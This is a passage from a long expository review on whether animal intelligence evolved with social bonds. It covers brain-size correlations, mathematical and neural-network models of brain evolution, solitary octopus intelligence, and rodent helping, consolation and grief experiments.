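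Whole-brain measurements may also hide differences between parts of the brain. Powell and colleagues note that when animals become active by day, visual regions tend to grow and regions for smell tend to shrink, so the change can fail to show in total brain size. Bouret, Paradis and colleagues (2024), in *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates*, measured two smaller regions, the frontal pole and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, in 16 species. The frontal pole contributes to metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex contributes to working memory.

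Both regions were larger in species that travelled further each day. Bouret and colleagues took longer daily travel as a sign of demanding foraging. Population density, their index of social demands, was significantly linked to the size of the frontal pole (standardised coefficient 0.38). Its link to the size of the other region was weaker (0.30) and just short of significance.

This suggests that social life and foraging place somewhat different demands on the brain, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the coefficients is small, the study covered only 16 species, and all these effects disappeared when Bouret and colleagues included whole-brain size in the model.

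### What caused what

Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. Group life may favour intelligence, intelligence may make group life possible, or a third factor such as predators may favour both. *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* (Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which animals' decisions shape their societies, which then shape selection on their minds. It also points out that group life can reduce the need for cognition. For example, an animal that can follow others to food has less need to remember where the food is.

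Researchers can test for selection more directly by asking whether cleverer individuals within a species survive better or have more young. *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* (Leadbeater and Thornton, 2025) cites a review by Madden and colleagues in which 70% of such studies found no effect.

That is weaker evidence against selection for intelligence than it sounds. If these studies have as little statistical power as those that Mizuno and colleagues examined, most of them would miss a real effect. An animal's test score may also depend on how hungry it is that day, and intelligence may have drawbacks that cancel out its benefits. But researchers have rarely observed the advantage that both hypotheses assume.

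Leadbeater and Thornton reject the division between social and ecological intelligence as artificial, because the challenges that wild animals face are interconnected. Many of the findings above fit this view. Primates live in groups partly to avoid predators, which is an ecological problem, and crowding increases competition for food. If the two kinds of pressure usually occur together, a large brain is a poor guide to an animal's drives.

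### Keeping track of others without caring about them

Even a perfect correlation between brain size and group size would not show that intelligence goes with social emotions such as attachment or sympathy. An animal in a group benefits from knowing who outranks it, who supports whom and who is likely to attack. It could know all this without caring what happens to the others, just as a cat can track a mouse without any concern for it. Dunbar and Shultz note that some herds of hoofed animals have no bonds between members and break up easily.

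The Tanganyika fish illustrate the problem. The social behaviour Ma and colleagues counted included ramming, biting and mouth fighting, and the larger-brained fish did not form stable groups. Most of the fish they filmed in the smaller-brained population lived in breeding pairs, which can share a shell. *The social lives of magpies* (2024), a doctoral thesis, reports that aggression plays a previously unrecognised role in the birds' cognitive performance.

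Shultz and Dunbar's work on primates suggests a similar conclusion. They recorded whether 11 kinds of behaviour occurred in 68 genera and looked for those that tended to occur together. Tool use, innovation and social learning clustered with deception and coalition forming. Care by fathers and helpers formed a separate cluster with joint defence of a range. The first cluster also included policing, in which animals intervene in others' conflicts, so it was not purely selfish. But the behaviours that seem to require the most intelligence were not the ones most obviously connected with care.

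Attachment could still be common among intelligent animals because company is useful to them, as it is to male chimpanzees. Dunbar and Shultz cite evidence from baboons, wild horses and dolphins that females with good social ties also do better, for instance by living longer or raising more surviving young.

A comparison of two macaque species suggests that animals with similar social skills can have different attitudes to one another. Rhesus macaques have a strict hierarchy, while Barbary macaques are more tolerant. Leadbeater and Thornton describe a study by Schwob and colleagues that found no difference between the two species in tests of social cognition. Schwob's team suggests that rhesus macaques might use their knowledge of what others can see to beat them to food, while Barbary macaques might use it to coordinate friendly contact.

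## Mathematical models of why large brains evolved

With a mathematical model, researchers can remove one evolutionary pressure and see how brains evolve without it, at least in simulated animals. Comparisons between species can't show what would have happened to primate brains if, for example, primates had lived in smaller groups. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, compares the problem to understanding racing cars. Working out from the laws of physics which combinations of engine size, mass and shape work best would help more than plotting these features for many cars, which would explain little about their design.

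Models are particularly useful for studying human brains, which tripled in size over about four million years, because this happened only once and there are no independent cases to compare. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) recommends building models of how it could have happened and keeping those that best match fossils and living people. Researchers can establish exactly what caused brains to grow in such a model, but this explains real brains only if the model resembles what happened.

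### Energy, skill and four kinds of challenge

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, modelled a population of females. Each divides her energy for growth among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body, and the way she divides it can evolve. Her brain learns and remembers skills, which she uses to get more energy. In simplified notation, her energy budget is

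E = K e M<sup>β</sup>

Here M is her body mass, and K and β are constants that describe how energy use rises with body mass. Her efficiency at getting energy, e, lies between 0 and 1 and rises with her skill. A kilogram of brain needs about ten times as much energy to maintain as a kilogram of ordinary body tissue, so a larger brain offsets its extra energy use only if it raises her skill enough.

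She uses her skills on four kinds of challenge. She faces the environment alone in ecological challenges, such as foraging, and with a partner of the same age in cooperative ones. She may also compete against another individual, or with a partner against another pair. The model fixes how often she meets each kind.

González-Forero and Gardner searched all possible mixes for the one that best reproduced a modern woman's brain (about 1.3 kg) and body (about 51 kg). The best fit was 60% ecological, 30% cooperative and 10% competition between groups, with no competition between individuals. For Neanderthals, whose brains and bodies were larger, it was 80% ecological and 20% cooperative.

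Cooperation made brains smaller in the model, although the 30% might seem to mean that it helped enlarge them. When cooperative challenges replaced ecological ones, each female could rely on her partner's skills instead of acquiring her own. With ecological challenges alone, the model produces brains and bodies of about Neanderthal size, according to *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024).

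Competition between individuals could make brains larger, but it left bodies too small. McElreath explains that rivals become more skilled too, so each gain in skill brings in less extra energy. A nut, by contrast, does not get harder to crack when an animal learns to crack it. If competition was too frequent, growing a brain stopped being worthwhile, and females put their energy into reproducing early.

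Human-sized brains also evolved in the model only if the benefits of learning leveled off slowly, so that a young female who already knew a lot could still gain by learning more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture might make this possible, because a learner can keep drawing on what others know, but they did not model culture.

The match with human brain size is less impressive than it sounds, because González-Forero and Gardner adjusted three independent percentages in the mix of challenges to fit two measurements, brain mass and body mass. They also chose several other values by hand to make childhood growth look roughly human.

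The evolutionary path the model predicts is a better test, and the results are mixed. The path to modern humans fits the fossils fairly well. But on the way to *Homo habilis*, an early human species, brain size swings between 400 grams and almost 1,000 grams, which González-Forero and Gómez-Robles consider unlikely. They also know of little data on how much time extinct humans spent on each kind of challenge. The model is therefore better evidence that solitary problem-solving could produce a large brain than that our ancestors spent 60% of their effort on it.

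### Large brains as a by-product of fertility

González-Forero later reworked the model to follow evolution step by step instead of calculating only where it would end. In this version, a female's chance of surviving is the same whatever her brain size. Her fertility depends only on how many mature ovarian follicles (the sacs that release eggs) she has. Selection therefore acts directly on follicles and on nothing else. In simplified notation, the change in brain size at age a is

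Δb<sub>a</sub> = ι Σ<sub>j</sub> L<sub>aj</sub> s<sub>j</sub>

The term s<sub>j</sub> is the strength of selection for more follicles at age j, and ι reflects the supply of new mutations. L<sub>aj</sub> measures how much genetic changes that enlarge the brain at age a also increase the number of follicles at age j. If every L<sub>aj</sub> were zero, brain size would not evolve.

In a demanding environment where learning continues to bring benefits, brain size and the number of follicles later in life become positively linked. Selection for more follicles then also enlarges the brain. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the human brain in this model a "spandrel", a term the biologists Gould and Lewontin used for a by-product of selection for something else.

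This conclusion depends on the assumptions, as they acknowledge. If intelligent females escaped predators more often, for example, selection would also act on intelligence directly. Even as a by-product, the brain is useful because it supplies the skills that bring in energy. When González-Forero also counted indirect effects, selection usually favoured larger brains early on and turned slightly against them near the end.

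The result shows that a large brain can evolve without any direct reward for cleverness, including cleverness about other people. The outcome also depends on the starting point. In one run that began with small-bodied ancestors, brains disappeared under the human mix of challenges, although the same ancestors evolved larger brains when the challenges were purely ecological.

### Learning alone and learning from others

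In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) built a model based on learning. They assume that a larger brain has drawbacks for an animal but can hold more useful knowledge, and that this knowledge helps the animal survive or reproduce. The knowledge could be about anything, from where to find water to how to deceive a rival.

The simulation began with 50 groups of ten individuals and ran for 200,000 generations under many different settings. Each individual inherited a brain size and a tendency to learn either from others or by trial and error. An individual with a brain of size b and no knowledge had a risk of death of b<sup>2</sup>/10,000, so a brain of size 100 with no knowledge was always fatal. Knowledge lowered the risk. An individual that learned by trial and error could immediately use a larger brain than its parent's, but one that only copied its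 parent would have little knowledge to fill the extra space.

Under most of the model's settings, animals evolved to learn mainly on their own. Most of these populations kept small brains, but some evolved large ones. Basava and colleagues, who tested this outcome on cephalopods, call it the "Asocial Brain Hypothesis" and describe it as unexpected. Among these solitary learners, larger brains correlated with less social learning (−0.23).

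Yet their brain size correlated with group size (0.42), because groups that knew more could support more members. The correlation was stronger (0.72) among populations that relied mainly on social learning, because a larger group also contained more knowledge to copy.

Under a narrow range of settings, social learning started a runaway process in which knowledge built up over generations and favoured larger brains, which allowed more knowledge to build up. Muthukrishna and colleagues classed a population as runaway if an individual with an average brain had less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the group's average knowledge alone.

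Populations that began as solitary learners needed almost perfect copying to reach that state. It also helped if their ancestors were already good at learning alone, which gave later generations something worth copying, and if knowledge brought large benefits in their environment. Reproductive success had to depend on knowledge, but only slightly, as it might in a nearly monogamous society. When the best-informed individuals had far more offspring than the rest, populations tended to become large-brained solitary learners and often died out.

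Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, found a similar process in a separate simulation. The process was more likely when some learned behaviours benefited the individual and others benefited the group.

### Neural networks in social dilemmas

McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, simulated the decision whether to cooperate, which neither the energy model nor the cultural one includes. They had small neural networks play two games repeatedly against one another. In one, the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators got 6 points each and two defectors got 2 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector got 7 and the cooperator got 1, so in a single round a player always scored higher by defecting.

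The other game was the snowdrift game, named after two drivers stuck behind the same drift. Each would prefer the other to dig, but would rather dig alone than stay stuck. Some cooperation persists in this game even in a single round, at a rate of about a quarter in these simulations.

McNally and colleagues measured a network's intelligence by its number of nodes. Some nodes did calculations on the points from the previous round, and others kept a memory of earlier rounds. Networks without these nodes either always cooperated or always defected. Each network's fitness was its average score minus a penalty for its nodes, so extra nodes raised fitness only if they improved the score by more than the penalty they added. Populations of 50 networks evolved for 50,000 generations, in ten runs of each game.

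More complex networks did evolve, and they used various strategies. Some resembled tit-for-tat, in which a player copies its opponent's last move, although many of these retaliated only after two or more defections. Others resembled a strategy called Pavlov, in which a player repeats its last move if it scored well. The networks also included grudge-holders, which stopped cooperating for good after a few defections, and false cooperators, which cooperated at first and then defected.

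Selection for complexity was strongest while cooperation was spreading from a low level. In the prisoner's dilemma, this selection was first driven by strategies that McNally and colleagues call "mean", which responded to their opponents but mostly behaved like constant defectors. "Kind" strategies such as tit-for-tat drove it later, once at least half of all moves were cooperative. When cooperation became common enough, networks that always cooperated could spread because they avoided the penalty for extra nodes. Defectors and false cooperators then exploited them, and cooperation fell again.

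Greater intelligence did not make the populations more cooperative overall. In the prisoner's dilemma, more complex populations cooperated somewhat less on average (a rank correlation of −0.23), and in the snowdrift game complexity and cooperation were almost uncorrelated (0.009). In both games, the range of cooperation widened with complexity, as very high and very low levels both became more common.

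Unconditional cooperation, the most generous strategy, was also one of the two simplest. McNally and colleagues suggest that close kinship may hold back the evolution of intelligence, because relatives can evolve to help one another without keeping track of who has helped them.

### Whether intelligence needs cooperative motives

None of these models includes motives as such. The females in González-Forero and Gardner's model cooperate for a fixed share of their challenges, and the learners in the cultural model copy others without liking or disliking them. McNally and colleagues remark that the states of their memory nodes might be compared to emotions. A network that had been cheated several times would carry a trace of this into the next round, rather like resentment. But a plain record of past moves would have the same effect, so the feeling may not be necessary.

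Two of the models clearly allow intelligence to evolve without cooperative behaviour. Large brains evolve in the energy model when every challenge is solitary, and in the cultural model when animals learn almost entirely by themselves. McNally and colleagues' results don't conflict with this, because their networks had only a social problem to solve, so intelligence could be useful only for that. Even there, selection favoured complex cheats as well as complex reciprocators.

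Cooperation may matter more for particular abilities. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (Gavrilets, 2015) models the evolution of the ability to combine efforts with other members of a group. This ability evolved under a much broader range of conditions when groups competed with one another than when they faced only nature. When they faced only nature, members tended to leave the work to others. Members of a species that became intelligent this way might be loyal to their own group and hostile to outsiders.

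The case for social drives is stronger in raising the young. In the energy model, a human-sized brain evolves only if mothers or other carers supply much of a child's energy while she is still learning. An animal whose brain takes years to grow may therefore need a parent that wants to look after it, even if adults do not need one another. The model assumes this care and does not explain how the motive for it evolves.

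Runaway culture may also need some social tolerance. Muthukrishna and colleagues represent copying accuracy with a single number, but they note that in real animals it depends on things such as imitation, understanding other minds, teaching and tolerance. Teaching usually requires some willingness to help, but an animal can learn by imitation from a rival that merely lets it come close enough to watch.

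## A natural test: intelligence in solitary octopuses and their relatives

Intelligent vertebrates with no social attachments at all are hard to find. Apes, dolphins and crows all form lasting bonds and look after their young. Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, which make up nearly all living cephalopods, usually do neither. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived over 500 million years ago, so their large brains evolved separately.

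*Grow Smart and Die Young* (Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) puts typical cephalopod lifespans at six months to two years, compared with more than 15 years for crows and more than 40 for apes. Many species breed once and die. Some mothers guard their eggs, but parents do not care for the young after hatching. Many squid swim in schools, but these are anonymous groups without lasting bonds. Cannibalism is common. Basava and colleagues found records of it in 21 of the 79 species they studied, and little information about the rest.

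If intelligence could evolve only in animals with rich social lives, cephalopods should not have much of it.

### What cephalopods can do

Wild octopuses open clams and similar prey by pulling the two halves of the shell apart or by drilling a hole and injecting a toxin, depending on the prey's size and species. They also avoid places where they used up the food on previous days, which suggests that they update their memory of where to hunt. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* (Mather, 2022) discusses their ability to navigate and to collect objects for later use.

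Captive octopuses take the lids off jars to reach prey. Some squirt water at floating objects, which researchers have classed as play. Veined octopuses carry pairs of coconut shells across the seabed and assemble them into a shelter when they need one. Young cuttlefish show false eyespots to predators that hunt by sight, but flee from predators that hunt by smell.

Some of this behaviour may be less clever than it looks. Amodio and colleagues point out that an octopus might carry coconut shells only because they once protected it from an attack, without planning for the next one. Experiments are also scarce and often small. For example, *A preliminary attempt to investigate mirror self-recognition in Octopus vulgaris* compared how four octopuses reacted to a mirror and to another octopus.

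Barton and Barrett's doubts about comparing intelligence across species extend to octopuses. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and a severed arm continues to explore. Barton and Barrett accept that octopuses behave intelligently, but they do not accept that similar behaviour implies similar thinking. Even so, octopuses learn and solve problems in a variety of situations, however their nervous systems produce this behaviour.

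Octopuses also seem to have something like curiosity. Richter and colleagues describe them as exploratory and attracted to new objects. In this respect octopuses resemble rats, which are far more social.

### Brain size in 79 species

Basava and colleagues tested predictions, publicly registered before their analysis, that came from the solitary learners in Muthukrishna and colleagues' model. If cephalopods are like these learners, their brains should be larger in complex habitats rich in food. The link between brain size and social life should be weak, absent or negative, because an animal that does not learn from others gains little from having more of them nearby.

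The team searched 3,933 papers for information on every species with comparable measurements of adult brains. They used Bayesian models that controlled for body length, ancestry and how much researchers had studied each species. For each effect, these models give an interval that has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the model is right.

| Trait | Estimated effect on brain size | 95% interval |
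|---|---|---|
| Living on or near the seafloor, not in open water | 0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
| Greater minimum depth | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
| Greater maximum depth | −0.10 | −0.26 to 0.04 |
| Living in schools, not alone | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |
| More kinds of foraging behaviour | −0.06 | −0.30 to 0.18 |
| More kinds of defence | −0.04 | −0.25 to 0.23 |

The effects are in standard deviations of brain volume on a logarithmic scale. For comparison, an increase of one standard deviation in body length goes with an increase of about 0.75 on this scale.

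Species that live on the seafloor or come into shallow water therefore tend to have larger brains for their size. Basava and colleagues connect this with the greater supply of food and variety of life there. Schooling species had somewhat smaller brains than solitary ones, but the interval includes zero, so the data fit a negative link between schooling and brain size, no link or a small positive one. A strong positive link is unlikely. The estimate was almost the same (−0.24) among the 54 species of squid, cuttlefish and their close relatives, so the large brains of solitary octopuses do not explain it.

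The social prediction was easy to satisfy, since only a clearly positive link would have counted against it. Even such a link might not have been decisive, because brain size and group size were positively correlated among solitary learners in the original simulation.

The prediction that species with larger brains would have more ways of foraging and defending themselves also failed. This is a problem for anyone who treats brain size as a measure of intelligence in cephalopods. Basava and colleagues point to gaps in the records, which is a reasonable explanation, since they had information on abilities such as long-term memory for only seven or eight species. They had also planned to combine several kinds of behaviour into one measure of complexity, but gave this up because the kinds did not vary together.

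The records of habitat, depth and social life were complete but coarse. The main analysis divided species into solitary and schooling, and its solitary group included 11 species that merely tolerate company. As a separate category, these 11 seemed to have larger brains than the strictly solitary species (0.37, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.79). This may be chance, and the 11 species are a mixed group, but mild sociability could still go with a larger brain.

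Schooling also occurs only among squid, cuttlefish and their close relatives, so the 79 species provide far fewer than 79 independent tests. The sample covers only about a tenth of living cephalopod species, and most of the brain measurements come from one animal per species.

Even the clearest result, the one for the seafloor, is a correlation. Complex habitats may favour larger brains, or larger brains may allow animals to live in complex habitats. The shallow seafloor is also richer in food and more complex than the open sea, so it is hard to tell whether food or complexity matters more.

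### Predators and the loss of the shell

Amodio and colleagues give more weight to predators. Around 530 million years ago, the shell of some snail-like molluscs became a buoyancy device, and a centralised brain seems to have evolved at about the same time. Around 275 million years ago, the shell moved inside the body in the ancestors of squid and cuttlefish, while the ancestors of octopuses lost it.

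Without an outer shell, cephalopods could live in many new habitats, but they were much easier to eat. An animal that will probably be eaten soon does best to breed early, so their lives stayed short. Amodio and colleagues propose that the same danger and the difficulty of finding food in these habitats favoured intelligence.

Good evidence supports the part of this account about lifespan. Nautiluses, which kept the outer shell, live for up to 20 years and breed several times. In the deep sea, where predators are scarcer, some octopuses brood a single clutch of eggs for more than 50 months.

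The link between predators and intelligence is less secure. Sea slugs and their relatives also lost their shells and evolved short lives, but they evolved defences such as poison instead of large brains. Amodio and colleagues suggest that cephalopods already had complex brains to build on when they lost their shells. This may be right, but it is an explanation after the fact.

Basava and colleagues' data are inconclusive. The number of kinds of predator had a weak positive link with brain size (0.08) and a stronger one among seafloor species (0.24), but both intervals included zero. Their count also had many gaps, and the number of kinds of predator is a poor guide to how often an animal is attacked. *Cerebrotypes in Cephalopods* finds similar brains in cuttlefish and shallow-water octopuses, and relates them to both habitat and predators.

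The two accounts are compatible and suggest much the same drives. An animal that hunts hidden food while other animals hunt it would benefit from hunger, caution and a tendency to explore. Neither account suggests that it would benefit from becoming attached to other octopuses.

### Octopuses in company

Octopuses are not always alone, however. Godfrey-Smith, Scheel and colleagues filmed a crowded site in Jervis Bay, Australia, where up to eight octopuses were visible at once (*In the line of fire*, 2022). In 21 hours of video, they counted 1,543 interactions, including fights, matings and reaches towards another octopus. The octopuses also threw shells, silt or algae 102 times, and 17 of these throws hit another octopus, some apparently on purpose.

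This frequent contact does not show that the octopuses wanted company, because they had other reasons to stay. Food was plentiful at the site and shelter seemed scarce outside it. Octopuses in laboratories form dominance hierarchies, but *I Know My Neighbour* warns that confinement may produce these, as it does in cats and lizards that are solitary or territorial in the wild. The larger Pacific striped octopus is a better exception, since its mated pairs sometimes share dens and food. A small experiment with the drug MDMA also suggests that octopuses can become more tolerant of company.

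Some octopuses hunt in groups with fish. In *Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups*, Sampaio, Sridhar and colleagues (2024) tracked 13 hunts by day octopuses and several species of fish in the Red Sea. Goatfish explored the reef and tended to set the direction, while the octopus largely determined whether and when the group moved. The octopus could reach prey in crevices, and the fish could catch what it flushed out.

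The octopus seemed to benefit too. An octopus hunting alone spread its web over rocks or coral about 7.6 times every 100 seconds, for under five seconds each time. With blue goatfish (the blue form of one goatfish species), and especially when blacktip groupers were absent, it did this only 2.4 times every 100 seconds, but for nearly 14 seconds each time. Sampaio and colleagues could not see how much the octopus caught, but in a separate experiment, octopuses kept their webs over baited objects longer than over empty ones, so longer attempts probably mean more food.

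Octopuses also punched some of their partners, mainly blacktip groupers, which wait in ambush and contribute little to the search. The octopuses punched less often when blue goatfish were present.

An octopus can therefore respond to what its partners do and drive some of them away, without a social life among its own kind. This looks like cooperation for food, which needs no affection. Octopuses and their relatives do face social problems, though. Amodio and colleagues note that mating can be dangerous because a partner may be a cannibal, and that some male cuttlefish court a female with one side of the body while imitating a female on the side facing a rival. Cephalopods are good evidence against the idea that intelligence needs bonds or cooperation, but weaker evidence against the Machiavellian version of the social hypothesis, in which intelligence evolved to outwit rivals.

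### Solitary mammals and reptiles

Kverková, Bělíková and colleagues (2018), in *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains*, studied 11 species of African mole-rat. All of them burrow and eat the underground parts of plants, but some live alone and others in large colonies where usually only one pair breeds. They are a useful comparison because their diet and habitat vary much less than among primates.

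The solitary species had more neurons in the forebrain, but they also had larger bodies, and brain size relative to body size did not differ. It is therefore safer to say that they matched their social relatives than that they surpassed them. Kverková and colleagues did not test behaviour. They suggest that group life favours larger brains only when members gain by manipulating one another, and a mole-rat that helps its parents breed may gain little from manipulating others.

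De Meester, Huyghe and Van Damme found that solitary lizards and snakes have larger brains than social ones, according to *Does the Post‐Natal Social Environment Influence Cognitive Development in a Social Gecko?* Their comparison does not clearly support the ecological hypothesis either, because Basava and colleagues report that it showed no link between brain size and habitat complexity.

Bears provide behavioural evidence. *Brain size predicts problem-solving ability in mammalian carnivores* (2016) tested 140 zoo animals with a puzzle box scaled to their size. Bears, which *The Brain Anatomy of the Brown Bear* describes as solitary, were the most successful family. Success was not linked to social life. *Big Cat Coalitions* cites a counterexample from a similar test, in which lions did better than solitary leopards and tigers. But lions were the only social species in that comparison,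 so some other difference between them and the other cats could explain the result.

Solitary mammals also depend on others more than octopuses do. A mother bear feeds and protects her cubs early in life, so bears still need some form of attachment between mother and young. An octopus hatchling has no parent to become attached to.

### How much intelligence can evolve without company

Considerable intelligence can evolve without a rich social life. Octopuses are the best evidence for this, because the evidence includes their behavior as well as their brain size. They are also evidence that intelligence, at least up to their level, does not require attachment to companions.

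Whether human-level intelligence can evolve in a solitary species is untested. Humans are the only species known to have reached it, and they are intensely social. An octopus has at most about 500 million neurons, compared with tens of billions in a human, and only a year or two to use what it learns. Octopuses have no parents or teachers to learn from, so each generation has to learn most things again. A human child depends on others for years of food and for most of what it learns, and no known solitary animal has a substitute for either.

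## Experiments on how animals respond to another's distress

Octopuses are intelligent but do not form attachments. Researchers have also studied the reverse question of whether an animal must be intelligent to respond to a companion's distress. In a typical experiment, they frighten, soak or trap one animal and record what another does. The results are easy to misread because the second animal may help for reasons unrelated to the first one's welfare.

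### What "empathy" covers

The word "empathy" covers several responses. One is emotional contagion, in which an animal takes on another's emotional state just by perceiving it. *Exploring rodent prosociality* (Charron, Talbot and Plamondon, 2025) describes an experiment in which a rat learned to freeze at a tone that came before an electric shock. An inexperienced rat that spent time with the first rat then froze at the tone too.

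Consolation is friendly contact with a distressed animal, such as grooming it. Targeted help is an action that suits the animal's problem, such as opening a door for a trapped companion. Concern based on understanding also requires the helper to want the other to be better off and to grasp what is wrong from the other's point of view. Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026), in *Animal empathy reconsidered*, give the example of a man who cooks an elderly neighbour a favourite meal she can no longer make.

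Of these, only concern makes another's welfare a final goal. A rat that opens a door to stop an unpleasant noise helps the other animal, but only as a means to getting quiet.

Frans de Waal and Stephanie Preston proposed that these responses are nested like Russian dolls. In the innermost layer, perceiving another's state produces the same state in the observer. Sympathetic concern and consolation form the next layer, and perspective-taking and targeted help form the outermost. If each layer depends on the ones inside it, an animal that understands another's feelings should also have some tendency to share them, which would link one kind of intelligence to sympathy.

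Newen and colleagues reject this strict order. They point out that people with psychopathy can be very good at taking another's perspective and can use this skill to do harm. An anaesthetist can calm a frightened patient without becoming frightened. Preston and colleagues have replied that people with narcissistic personality disorder can still share others' feelings, but do so less or with less motivation. Even if they are right, understanding and concern can vary separately.

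As an alternative, Newen and colleagues rate animals on five dimensions. Each dimension combines four or five abilities, rated 0 if absent, 2 if weak and 4 if strong. Averaging their ratings gives these profiles:

| Dimension | Rats and mice | Dogs and wolves | Crows, ravens and jays | Great apes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registering another's emotions | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Registering another's situation | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
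| Taking another's perspective | 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Flexible behaviour | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Social coordination | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

Newen and colleagues emphasise how similar the dog and crow families are, although the lineages that led to mammals and birds separated long ago. They attribute the similarity to convergent evolution in social species. But the crow family's ratings are closer to those of the apes than to those of the dog family. The ratings are also rough, because each group gets the score of its best species and an ability that nobody has studied properly counts as absent.

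These profiles can't show whether sympathy increases with intelligence, because they partly measure intelligence. The rating for flexible behaviour, for example, includes tool use and self-control. The rating for consolation alone is more useful. Consolation is rated strong in apes, the crow family and rodents, and weak in dogs and wolves, though the evidence for rodents and dogs is less secure.

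### The trapped-rat experiment

In the best-known experiment on targeted help in animals, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011, *Helping a cagemate in need*) shut one rat in a restraining tube and let its cagemate roam around it for one session a day over 12 days. The free rat could open the tube by pushing its door over, but the researchers didn't train it to do this or reward it with food.

Of 30 free rats with a cagemate trapped in a tube, 23 learned to open the tube's door regularly, after about a week on average. In the control groups, the tube was empty, contained a toy rat, or was empty while a cagemate sat behind a perforated screen. Only 5 of these 40 control rats became regular openers, so the rats with a trapped cagemate were not just playing with the door.

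In another version, nine free rats had a second tube with five chocolate chips inside. They opened both tubes about equally quickly, and in about half the trials the freed cagemate got some of the chocolate. On average, the free rats ate 3.5 of the five chips, compared with 4.8 for rats whose other tube was empty.

Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues tested whether the rats just wanted company by changing the apparatus so that the trapped rat came out into a separate arena. Nine rats kept releasing their cagemates for weeks but gradually stopped opening an empty tube. However, all nine had already learned to open the door in an earlier stage, when opening it led to contact. The experimenters had dropped three other rats that were not opening the door by the end of that stage.

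When critics repeated the experiment without the earlier stage, free rats did not learn to release a cagemate they could not then join. Rats that had learned to open the door kept opening it even when this no longer freed anyone. Once released, trapped rats often went back into the tube, which suggests they no longer found it very unpleasant. The critics concluded that free rats open the door for company, and that trapped rats leave at first because the tube is unfamiliar. Heslin and Brown (2021) gave rats a choice between helping and social contact, and found no preference for helping.

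Other results are harder to explain by a wish for company. Newen and colleagues cite a study by Cox and Reichel in which rats helped whether or not they could interact afterwards. Sato, Tan and colleagues (2015) found in *Rats demonstrate helping behavior toward a soaked conspecific* that rats quickly learned to let a cagemate out of a pool of water. The rats opened the door quickly only when the cagemate was in distress, but a rat that just wanted company should do the same for a comfortable cagemate.

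A drug experiment suggests that a rat's own emotions affect whether it helps. In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016) gave free rats midazolam, which reduces anxiety. These rats released trapped cagemates less often than untreated rats did, but they still opened a tube to get chocolate, so they could work the door. A different drug, which blocks the body's response to adrenaline but acts mainly outside the brain, did not reduce helping.

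This result fits the idea that the free rat catches the trapped rat's distress and acts to end it. It does not rule out that the free rat wants company, because a calmer rat might also want company less, and the chocolate test would not detect that. Too much distress seems to interfere with helping. In the same study, the rats whose stress hormones rose most when they saw a trapped cagemate later helped least.

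*Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* (2020) suggests that learning to open the door may also provide some of the motivation. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice* (2019) attributes similar behaviour in mice to interest in the tube. Rats also do not always value companionship as much as food. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) trained rats to open the door before testing them. The rats opened it more often for a cagemate than for an empty tube, but most often for food.

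Charron and colleagues review experiments that avoid some of these problems because the helper gains no contact. In one, a rat could press either of two levers for food, but one of them also shocked a rat next door. Rats came to press the harmful lever less, but they were less inclined to avoid it when it delivered three pellets and the harmless lever only one. Which sex seems more sympathetic depends on the test. In a later version, where the only alternative to the harmful lever gave no food, female rats tended to give more shocks than males, but in the 2011 experiment all six females became regular openers, compared with 17 of the 24 males.

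Rats clearly respond to another rat's distress, and a desire for company probably explains some, but not all, of their helping. None of these experiments shows that a rat wants its companion to be better off. The 2011 paper concludes only that rats act to end distress, which could be the trapped rat's or their own.

### Consolation

Animals can console each other without an ape's intelligence. Prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs, groom companions that have been stressed. In experiments by Burkett, Andari and colleagues (2016), they began within the first minute of being reunited. The contact comforted the stressed voles. Those that rested alone were later more anxious than unstressed voles, but those that spent the same time with a companion were not. These results weaken the older view that consolation is a sign of advanced cognition, which was based partly on apes being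 the clearest example.

Benz-Schwarzburg and Wrage (2023), in *Caring animals and the ways we wrong them*, list dogs, dolphins, elephants, primates and members of the crow family as other animals that console. They cite studies including Fraser and Bugnyar (2010) on ravens and Plotnik and de Waal (2014) on elephants.

Much of the evidence outside the laboratory comes from watching animals after a fight or a scare. If victims receive more friendly contact than at quiet times, bystanders are responding to something, though not necessarily the victim's feelings. Newen and colleagues note that consoling also reduces stress in the consoler. Williams (2023), in *Pain*, writes that consolation after conflict may serve other purposes. For example, a bystander might be trying to avoid becoming the next target.

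A better test would record which animal approaches the other, measure stress in both, and give the bystander an easy way to leave. A bystander that only wanted to end its own discomfort could then walk away from a whimpering companion, so staying would suggest concern for the companion.

### Grief

Grief shows how attachment affects an animal after its companion is gone. In *On the nature of grief*, Dashti and Goncalves (2026) define grief as a prolonged response to the loss of a close bond, usually with a phase of agitation and searching followed by withdrawal. By this definition, an animal can grieve without understanding death. They point out that people readily accept that very young children grieve, although the children may not have a full concept of death either.

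The best evidence for such a response comes from separating bonded animals. A male zebra finch separated from its mate has raised stress hormones, even with other males for company. The hormone levels return to normal when its mate comes back, but not when it is given a new female. This suggests the bird misses its mate in particular rather than company in general.

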